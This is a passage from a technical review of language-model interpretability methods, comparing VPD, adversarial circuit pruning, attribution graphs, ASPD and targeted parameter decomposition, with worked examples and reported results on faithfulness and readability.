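The same kind of search changes what one would conclude about a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Hundreds of subcomponents matter somewhere on this prompt, so the developers pruned them to those that matter for "her". They kept the subcomponents fixed, gave each one a new importance at each token, and lowered these importances for as long as "her" stayed probable. They pruned once with random and adversarial masks and once with the importances alone as masks.

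| Pruning | Subcomponents left | "her", using the importances as masks | "her", others at random strengths | "her", others at the worst strengths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the adversarial search | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| With the importances alone | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The set of six fails under the search, although it looks like an excellent explanation. Four of its members form a path from "princess" through the first layer's MLP to the last layer's attention, which carries the information that the subject is female to the position of "lost". The other two, in the third layer's MLP, respond to the verb and make pronouns such as "her" more likely. The set also works on "The lady lost her crown". However, it gives "her" a far higher probability than the model does, which is a warning sign.

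A likely reason is that it leaves out subcomponents that lower the scores of other predictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group of subcomponents raises the score of "her" by 4, a second raises "his" by 6, and a third lowers "his" by 4. With all three groups active, "her" leads by 2 and gets a probability of 0.88 against "his". With only the first group active, "her" leads by 4 and gets 0.98, so the other two groups seem unnecessary. But removing only the third group puts "his" ahead by 2, and the probability of "her" falls to 0.12.

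Pruning with random masks didn't expose the problem. It left 14 subcomponents, and the adversarial search again lowered the probability of "her" to below 0.0005. The developers also removed the second layer's attention output subcomponents at the last position of the bracket prompt from the previous section. In the original model, this lowered the probability of `>` from 0.547 to 0.015. In the pruned graph, the same removal left the probability at about 1.000 with the importances as masks, but lowered it to 0.021 under the adversarial search. Someone who tested only with the importances as masks would have concluded that the second layer's attention was dispensable.

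The same problem may affect circuits found without weight decomposition. Researchers commonly look for a circuit by finding the fewest heads, neurons or latents that preserve a behaviour when everything else is turned off or replaced. The developers believe that many circuits found this way are unfaithful for the same reason, but their direct evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, so how often this happens elsewhere is unknown. Their evidence is still a reason to be careful with results such as the three latents that fully restored verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B. Those latents are enough to produce the behaviour, but the intact network may also use other units.

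The larger graph isn't necessarily right either. The developers say that all 150 subcomponents probably play some role, since pruning would otherwise have removed them. But pruning against an adversary also keeps any subcomponents needed to resist it, and the developers agree that an adversary can be too strict. Even with all 150 subcomponents, the probability drops below the model's own.

Small graphs can still suggest hypotheses worth testing. For "The prince lost", pruning without the search again left six subcomponents, and those carrying information from "prince" were less specific to one gender than their counterparts for "princess". That suggests the model predicts "his" by default unless something signals a woman. On the princess prompt, removing one attention output subcomponent from the original model did make "his" its top prediction.

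### Whether mechanisms add up

VPD's developers argue that it requires fewer assumptions than dictionaries do. A transcoder replaces a layer with a wider one of a different form, while any combination of VPD's parts is a possible setting of the original weights. But VPD still assumes that mechanisms add up to the weights, and critics of SPD have disputed this assumption.

Their objection starts from linear steps. Suppose a matrix $W$ reads features along directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$. If these directions are linearly independent, we can find vectors $r_i$ with $r_i \cdot v_i = 1$ and $r_i \cdot v_j = 0$ for every other $j$, and on the space the features span,

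$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (W v_i)\, r_i^\top.$$

Each part then handles one feature without disturbing the others. With more features than dimensions, no such $r_i$ exist, and the requirement that the parts add up to $W$ rules out one part per feature, as it did for the identity matrix in the five-feature model. SPD returns the matrix as a single part, which the critics say reveals nothing. They expect the parts of a network in superposition to add up to more than its weights, because several computations use the same weights.

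The developers reply that real networks have nonlinearities, and that SPD splits a matrix when later neurons treat the features differently. If the network applies one rotation to everything, they want to see one rotation, not five separate rules for five features. They also distinguish features from circuits, because a space can hold more feature directions than it has dimensions, but a network can't hold more independent circuits than it has weights. In their theoretical constructions, the circuits' weights add up exactly to the network's weights. Shi and colleagues review a result that supports this distinction. For certain families of Boolean tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to be able to compute every task than a layer needs to store the answers.

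The critics were especially doubtful about MLP output matrices, whose outputs can reach the output scores without passing through another layer of neurons. In the language model, VPD did find specialised parts in such a matrix. Removing one subcomponent of the last MLP's output matrix lowered the probability of `>` from 0.547 to 0.158. This shows that VPD doesn't always return such matrices as blocks, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because that matrix reads from 3,072 neurons and so has room for 3,072 independent directions. The remaining dispute is partly about whether a "mechanism" should be the shortest correct rule, such as a single rotation, or an account of what happens to each feature.

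Superposition raises a different difficulty, which concerns what the parts do together. In the five-feature model, write $A_c = w_c e_c^\top$ for the parts of the first matrix and $B_c = e_c w_c^\top$ for the parts of the second. Their combined effect before the offset and the ReLU is

$$W^\top W = \sum_{c} B_c A_c + \sum_{c \neq c'} B_c A_{c'}.$$

The five terms in the first sum each carry a feature to its own output. The twenty in the second carry features to the wrong outputs and exist only because the directions overlap. Anthropic called such by-products "interference weights" in a 2025 note. The effects of the parts don't add up the way their weights do, because every part also interacts with the parts for other features.

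Training may also build in corrections for this interference. In the five-feature model, for example, the offset of −0.31 cancels what neighbouring corners of the pentagon contribute. A network with a single feature would not need this offset, so it belongs to no single feature's mechanism. If a large model's weight matrices contain similar corrections, VPD has to assign them to one of the mechanisms involved, give them parts of their own, or leave them in $\Delta$. The sum would be correct in each case, but the idea that every part is one mechanism would be wrong.

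### What the training text decides

A decomposition whose parts add up to the weights can distinguish network A from network B. But how VPD divides the weights still depends on data, because it learns from text which subcomponents the network needs.

Suppose a layer passes two numbers on unchanged, and in all the text used for the decomposition the two numbers are equal. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\0&1 \end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1&1\\1&1 \end{pmatrix}}_{P} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1&-1\\-1&1 \end{pmatrix}}_{Q}$$

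is an ideal decomposition. Both parts have rank one, and $Q$ outputs zero on all the data, so $P$ is the only part the network needs. On the new input $(1,0)$, however, $P$ alone gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, while the layer gives $(1,0)$. A researcher who studied only $P$ would conclude that the layer handles the two numbers together, which is the same mistake that Olah's transcoder led to on its repeated input.

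The mistake is easier to correct here than in a transcoder, which has no record of what it missed. $Q$ is still in the decomposition, and switching every part on recovers the original layer. But training never pushed the network that predicts importance to mark $Q$ as needed, so it may not do so on unfamiliar text.

Rare behaviour raises a similar problem, because weights that matter only after a very unusual phrase could end up in $\Delta$ or among the subcomponents that count as unused, where no one is likely to look. The developers suggest running VPD on a chosen subset of texts, mainly to save computing power, and this could also reveal such weights. The subset can't be too small, though, because Christensen and Smith found that training on a few sentences leaves enough spare weights to build a new circuit.

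### Simple weights and simple computations

VPD prefers parts of low rank that the network needs rarely, and neither property is the same as simplicity. The developers give an example from a toy model called ping-pong superposition, in which layers of width 21 hold 64 rank-one circuits and only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share the same source or target neurons. If eight circuits all write along $u$, their sum is

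$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} u\,v_i^\top = u\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{8} v_i\Big)^{\!\top},$$

which again has rank one. By rank, eight unrelated circuits are as simple as one, and the importance penalty gives no reason to separate them either.

The frequency penalty closes this gap, but the developers expect that rank may fail as a measure in other ways they haven't identified.

For example, an MLP that reads a single number $t$ and writes along a single direction has two rank-one matrices. With 3,072 ReLU neurons and suitable offsets, it can still compute a function of $t$ with 3,072 bends. VPD would identify what this MLP reads and where it writes, but a researcher would still have to find out which function it computes. The ten neurons that approximate $x^2$ and the ten that approximate $x^3$ are a milder case, since their output matrices have the same rank whichever function they compute.

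*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* puts the general point in terms of description length. Dictionary training optimizes for a short description of the activations, and VPD optimizes for a short description of the weights in use, but researchers want a short description of the computation. VPD's developers say they have no principled measure of how simple a part's computation is.

The opposite objection to the frequency penalty is that some of the most important mechanisms may be active on nearly every token, and a method that looks for rarely needed parts could handle them badly. For example, a circuit that steers a model's text towards some goal might be rarely active on pretraining text but active most of the time after further training.

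VPD can find such parts. It found the query and key subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens, which the network needs almost everywhere. But it penalizes each use of a common part more than each use of a rare one. At the published settings, the penalty per use of a fully needed subcomponent is $1 + \tfrac12\log_2(1+s)$, where $s$ is the number of tokens in the batch that need it. In a batch of 32,768 tokens, the penalty is 8.5 if every token needs the subcomponent and about 3.5 if one token in a thousand does. This moderately favors splitting common mechanisms into rarer ones, and only the masks counteract it.

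Parts of this kind are also easier to find than to explain. A language model labelled each subcomponent by looking at texts on which it matters, but when a subcomponent matters everywhere, those texts give little evidence of what it does. One label reads "fires universally on most tokens". Removing one such attention output subcomponent in the last layer nearly destroyed the bracket prediction, and the developers could only suggest that it sets the usual size of the activations. If most of a larger model's computation uses parts like these, a decomposition might list them correctly without making the model much easier to understand.

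### From attributions to a computation

The graphs for "her" and for the bracket are attribution graphs, like those built from CLTs. The developers use gradients to estimate how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a prompt, and they block each gradient from passing through other subcomponents so that it reflects only direct effects. Unlike a computational graph, an attribution graph doesn't contain the rules for computing each node's value from the values before it, so it can't produce an output without the original model.

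Multiplying gradient by activation can give two neurons the same edges even when they follow different rules. For example, one neuron might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ and another $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ come from two subcomponents. If both inputs equal 1, the method gives each an influence of 1 on either neuron. But removing $b$ takes the first neuron from 1 to 0, because it responds only to the combination, and the second from 2 to 1.

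Attributions can also get the strength of an influence badly wrong. Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two positions, and one pair of subcomponents raises the first position's score by 10, which brings that position's share of the attention to 0.99995. A small change in the score hardly alters this share, so the gradient is about 0.000045 and the attribution about 0.00045. Without the pair, the share would fall to 0.5, so the attribution understates the pair's effect about a thousandfold.

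To write down the actual rules, researchers would have to describe how subcomponents combine inside each MLP, where many of them feed the same neurons. The developers' preliminary results suggest that these interactions are simpler than they might have been. They speculate that the masks cause this, because subcomponents would be hard to remove freely if many of them interacted. For now, VPD identifies candidate pieces of the computation and traces which ones influence which, but in most cases it doesn't show what they compute together.

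### Editing emoticons

If subcomponents are working parts of the network, changing one should change its function and little else. The developers tried this with emoticons such as `:)`. Six subcomponents of the third layer's MLP output matrix respond specifically to the first character of an emoticon, and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. The developers took one of them, with read direction $v_c$ and write direction $u_c$, and made it write towards the token "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face:

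$$W' = W - \Big(u_c + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert}\Big) v_c^\top.$$

Here $u_o$ is the vector the model uses to score "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons.

The developers compared the manual edit with LoRA adapters, which are small trained changes to a weight matrix. They trained adapters for the same matrix to predict "o" after the first character of an emoticon and leave other predictions unchanged. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and, separately, on text in general. Adapters trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects near emoticons than the manual edit did, but more on text in general. Adapters trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on both measures.

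The edit did what the developers intended without any examples of the desired behaviour, and it was the first technique they tried. They say they chose the task because the model had subcomponents devoted to it, so it isn't a typical case. The test also favours the edit because the developers defined the target tokens as those on which the chosen subcomponent matters. This excludes any emoticons that the subcomponent misses, and the existence of five similar subcomponents suggests that it may miss some. But the adapters' training examples came from the same definition, so the adapters also benefited from VPD, which had located the right places in the text.

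The experiment provides limited evidence about mechanisms because the edit discards the subcomponent's write direction. The edit's success depends on how well the read direction detects emoticons, so a linear probe or an SAE latent that detected them equally well might support the same edit. A stronger test would keep both directions and use them to predict what the model does when the subcomponent is removed.

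### One decomposition or many

Lee Sharkey, one of VPD's developers, compared runs with different random seeds and found quite different subcomponents. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* responds by questioning whether a network has one true set of mechanisms. It argues that neural networks are easy to train because so many settings of the weights work well, and that good decompositions might be just as plentiful. On this view, agreement between seeds is desirable, but faithfulness matters more.

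The comparison with training is limited, because the fact that many sets of weights can do the same job doesn't imply that one fixed set can be divided into parts in many ways. The identity matrix is better support, since it has no unique split. But the disagreement between its correct decompositions is harmless, because they all contain the same rank-two mechanism once we group the parts.

If decompositions from different seeds differed mostly in how they divide up shared mechanisms, grouped subcomponents should match much better across seeds than single ones. They matched only slightly better, with an average similarity of 0.32 compared with 0.28. The grouping may have failed to collect the right parts. If it didn't, the decompositions differ in more than how they divide up shared mechanisms, and comparing their predictions for the same removals in the original model would show whether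 both can be right.

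## Methods that tie activation features to the weights

A VPD subcomponent reads from one direction and writes to another, as does a dictionary latent through its encoder and decoder. Several recent methods use this similarity to combine the two approaches. Some relate a dictionary to the network's weights, and others learn a dictionary and pieces of the weights together.

### Reading a latent's role from nearby weights

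The cheapest option leaves the dictionary as it is. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply each latent's directions by the network's own matrices, without running any text. They do this in four ways:

1. The encoder direction and the input token vectors show which tokens would activate the latent directly.
2. The decoder direction and the output token vectors show which next tokens the latent makes more likely.
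3. The decoder direction and the next layer's query weights show how the latent changes what a position attends to.
4. The decoder direction and the next layer's key weights show how the latent changes which later positions attend to it.

Liu and Deng applied this to released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. One latent in Gemma 2 9B, for example, promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". They call a latent semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in the Gemma models and a fifth of those in Llama meet these criteria for output tokens. These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs, ranging from 10% to 50% for Gemma. The way the shares change with depth depends less on the cutoffs. In Llama, the share of latents tied to output tokens rises from near zero in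 the first layers to over half in the last, while the share tied to input tokens falls.

To check the second calculation, Liu and Deng switched off up to 100 semantic latents per layer, each on the text that activates it most. The score of the latent's top token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Switching off a non-semantic latent at the same position changed that token's score by only 0.02 to 0.13. This contrast is weak evidence because they chose the token that the semantic latent writes towards, so some effect was almost certain. They also matched the two latents only on the length of their decoder directions, not on how active they were, so switching off the semantic latent may have been a bigger change.

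The attention results are more useful, because attribution graphs usually hold attention patterns fixed. Liu and Deng looked for "query specialists", latents that would give over 95% of a head's attention to ten other latents if every latent in the dictionary competed. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% of latents qualify, compared with 10% in Llama. The predictions also held in real text, where only latents at the current and earlier tokens compete. Switching off a query specialist typically changed the chosen head's attention at least 43 times as much as switching off its match did.

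The method depends on the dictionary, so feature splitting affects it too. Suppose a broad latent scores 6 with one key and 0 with 99 others. The first key then gets 80% of the attention. If the dictionary instead has two narrower latents, each 45 degrees from the broad one, each alone scores 4.2 with that key and gives it 41%. Neither would look like a specialist, although together they have the same effect. Liu and Deng acknowledge this weakness. They also leave out reconstruction error and examine attention only in the next layer. The three decoder calculations can't distinguish networks A and B either, because both networks use the same weights after $h$.

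### Training for sparse links

Even if every latent has a clear role, a layer can still connect each one to hundreds of others. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addresses this during training. The method trains two TopK SAEs together, one on an MLP's input and one on its output. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and also penalises links between the two sets of latents. For active latents, the link from input latent $j$ to output latent $i$ is

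$$J_{ij} = e_i^\top\, J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\, v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the input latent's decoder direction, $e_i$ is the output latent's encoder direction, and $J_{\mathrm{MLP}}$ is the table of the MLP's local derivatives. With $k$ active latents on each side, at most $k^2$ links can be nonzero on a token, or 1,024 for $k = 32$.

The MLP's weights enter the loss through $J_{\mathrm{MLP}}$, as they do in Jacobian matching for transcoders, so in principle the links can differ between network A and network B. But this method keeps the real MLP and trains dictionaries to make its derivatives simple.

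The penalty can also favor one dictionary over another that reconstructs equally well. Suppose a layer computes $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1 > x_2 > 0$ on all the data. Latents for $x_1$, $x_2$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ give four links. Replacing the output latents with the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ reduces this to two, because each input then drives a single output latent. But keeping the output latents and rotating the input latents in the same way also gives two links. The penalty therefore fits the two dictionaries to each other but doesn't determine either one. Sparse links make a circuit easier to read, but they aren't evidence that the network itself divides the computation that way.

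### One latent for each piece of weight

Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD) learns a dictionary and rank-one pieces of a weight matrix at the same time. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a matrix has too many possible decompositions, and that activations can show which of them the network uses.

For a matrix $W$ with input $x$, ASPD learns components $u_c v_c^\top$ and an encoder that reads the nearby residual stream $r$. Each of the encoder's latents, $s_c(r)$, has two jobs. It helps to reconstruct the residual stream, as in an SAE, and it switches component $c$ on or off:

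$$\hat y = \sum_{c\,:\,s_c(r) > 0} (v_c \cdot x)\,u_c.$$

Leaving out scaling factors, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASPD}} = \lVert Wx - \hat y \rVert_2^2 + \lVert r - \hat r \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat r$ is the reconstruction of the residual stream. An average of 32 components may be active per token. The error comes from the matrix itself rather than the model's final output, so training doesn't have to send a signal back through all the later layers.

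This makes ASPD much easier to scale than VPD. Unlike VPD, however, ASPD doesn't require the components to add up to $W$, and its training never tests what happens when unneeded components are partly on. $W$ enters the loss only through its outputs on the data, so ASPD, like a transcoder, can't distinguish network A from network B.

In the five-feature model, VPD's masks reject the false split of the identity matrix into five parts $w_c w_c^\top$. ASPD can accept this split. If only one feature is present at a time, the five parts give a perfect reconstruction with one active component, and a dictionary with one latent per feature also suits ASPD's other loss term. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their method, in which the encoder direction also serves as the read direction. They call this "PD Transcoder" and count it as a form of parameter decomposition. One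 could equally conclude that ASPD is a kind of transcoder for a single matrix, with the same difficulty in showing that it has found the mechanism.

### Readability against faithfulness

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma 2 2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen 3 8B. They scored readability with an odd-one-out test like the one VPD's developers used, where guessing scores 0.20.

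| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| PD Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Ignoring importances below 0.1 raised VPD's score to 0.53 on GPT-2 small, but the score stayed near chance on the larger models. Adjusting the sparsity penalty automatically didn't help either. These results are good evidence that VPD is hard to apply to larger models, though they don't test VPD at its best, because its developers trained it on a whole network and about six times as much text.

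ASPD's own scores are weaker evidence about the weights, because the encoder selects the texts that count as examples of a component. The encoder also serves as an SAE, and SAE latents are often readable. To test the components, Cao and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each matrix's output and found the latent that each component affected most. A language model rated the component and the latent as more similar in meaning than random pairs in all three models, by 1.02 points on a three-point scale for GPT-2 small, 0.30 for Gemma and 0.61 for Qwen. So a component's output is at least related to when the component is active.

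They also subtracted components from the real matrix to see whether this changed a chosen latent of the separate SAE more than others. In Qwen, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as random ones, compared with 2.5 times for PD Transcoder and 0.9 for VPD. But for both ASPD and PD Transcoder, only about 5% of the total change was in the chosen latent, and the rest was in latents that the edit was supposed to leave alone. The test also measured changes only on tokens where the chosen latents were active, although an edit to a fixed matrix applies at every token and can affect the others too.

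Cao and colleagues separately restored two of VPD's requirements to PD Transcoder. Adding a penalty that pushes the components to add up to $W$ lowered its readability on Qwen from 0.60 to 0.36. Switching unneeded components back on at random during training lowered it from 0.60 to 0.22. They left both requirements out of ASPD for this reason, although they concede that the second could make components easier to edit independently and prevent feature splitting.

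The drop may occur because the requirements are hard to optimise in a large model, in which case better training could recover readable components that also satisfy them. Or the components may be readable only because they don't have to satisfy the requirements, which would mean that they describe the activations better than they describe the weights. These experiments can't show which explanation is right, but low readability is a weak reason to abandon a test of faithfulness.

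### A test on a known circuit

For a test on a whole network, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once. They used 6,144 components per matrix, or 442,368 in total, of which about 2,300 are active per token. The components contain about a billion numbers, compared with 85 million in the matrices, so the decomposition is useful only if a researcher can understand a behaviour from a few components.

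They tried this on indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads GPT-2 small uses for this task. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before, either directly or through the word that followed it. S-inhibition heads, named after the repeated subject, pass this information to the last position, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John" so that they copy "Mary".

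ASPD's training used no information about this circuit, and it found plausible components for each step:

- In a head that detects duplicates, query and key components for "John" match the second mention to the first.
- In an induction head, a query component for names pairs with a key component for words that follow a name, which directs attention from the second "John" to "went".
- In an S-inhibition head, a query component for prepositions pairs with a key component that responds to names and pronouns, more strongly if they are repeated.
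- In a name mover head, a component for women promotes women's names as the next word and suppresses men's.

Removing the query and key components for a step strongly reduced the expected attention. The components also connect across layers, with outputs of the duplicate-detecting and induction heads among the strongest inputs to the S-inhibition head, as in the known circuit. The components are more informative than a list of heads because they indicate what each head responds to.

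But the researchers already knew which heads and positions to examine, so the test doesn't show that ASPD could have discovered the circuit. They also measured how the removals affected attention patterns, not whether the model still answered "Mary". Cao and colleagues report that some components are too broad. They found none for "the word after John", only for words that follow a name. In this sentence, both "and" and "went" follow names, so the two components they found don't explain why the induction head attends to "went" rather than "and".

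The name mover head has the same gap. Cao and colleagues found no component specific to "Mary". A component for women could explain why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not how it would choose correctly between "Mary" and "Alice". They also found many similar components for words that follow a name, only a few of which mattered, and suggest that this could be feature splitting. They think more components per matrix might supply the missing details, but that could also increase the splitting.

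### Decomposing only what chosen texts need

Targeted parameter decomposition keeps VPD's strict tests but uses less computing power because it explains less of the network. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) train on both ordinary background text and target texts, on which they want to explain the network's behavior. On target texts, an adversarial search can shrink the unneeded subcomponents and the remainder $\Delta$, as in VPD. On background text, $\Delta$ stays fully on and can hold everything the network doesn't use on the target texts.

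The background text constrains the parts when the data is very narrow. If researchers decompose the five-feature model using only inputs with the second feature, the weights for the other four features never matter, so the parts can take arbitrary values there, which would have unpredictable effects on other inputs. With background text, the method finds one clean part for the second feature in the encoding matrix and another in the decoding matrix.

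Vigouroux and Sharkey also applied the method to VPD's four-layer language model, targeting text in CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. A model with only these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS, which is still substantial, and at least 2 on every other language they tried. Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific, such as one for indentation in CSS that didn't respond to indentation in Python.

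The strongest evidence comes from a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its token vectors. Python programmers usually abbreviate the libraries numpy and pandas as "np" and "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey used `import numpy as` and `import pandas as` as the only target texts and found 248 subcomponents. They then chose two pairs, each with one subcomponent specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in ordinary code, and its predictions barely changed on most other text. They tried no other pairs. This is a better test than VPD's emoticon edit because it uses the write directions that the method found, and training never optimised for swaps.

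The drawback is that the parts depend on the target texts. In the four-layer model, the targeted decomposition needs only 77 subcomponents for the two prompts, while the full one needs 1,708 for the same prompts. Suppose that on both prompts one mechanism always writes $2u_1$ and another always writes $3u_2$ in the same matrix. A single part that writes $2u_1 + 3u_2$ can then replace both, and the target texts give no way to separate them. In the five-feature model, targeting one feature yields only a rank-one slice of the identity matrix, while targeting three yields the whole rank-two mechanism. Decompositions with different random seeds agreed well on the two prompts, but agreement doesn't show that a part is a complete mechanism.

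Backup mechanisms are also a problem, as they are for full decompositions. If two mechanisms can each produce the right output alone, the method can keep one and leave the other in $\Delta$. Shrinking the second doesn't change the output while the first is active, so even an adversarial search won't reveal the omission.

Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this in a toy model trained to copy a number in two separate ways. They looked for the same problem in their language models by removing each subcomponent twice, once from the full model and once from the recovered parts alone. If removal does more damage in the second case, $\Delta$ probably contains a backup. The test works only for a small share of subcomponents. They found no clear sign of missing backups for numpy and pandas, but some preliminary evidence of them for CSS. If there is such a backup, the model could still produce a behaviour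 after someone removes the recovered parts to erase it.
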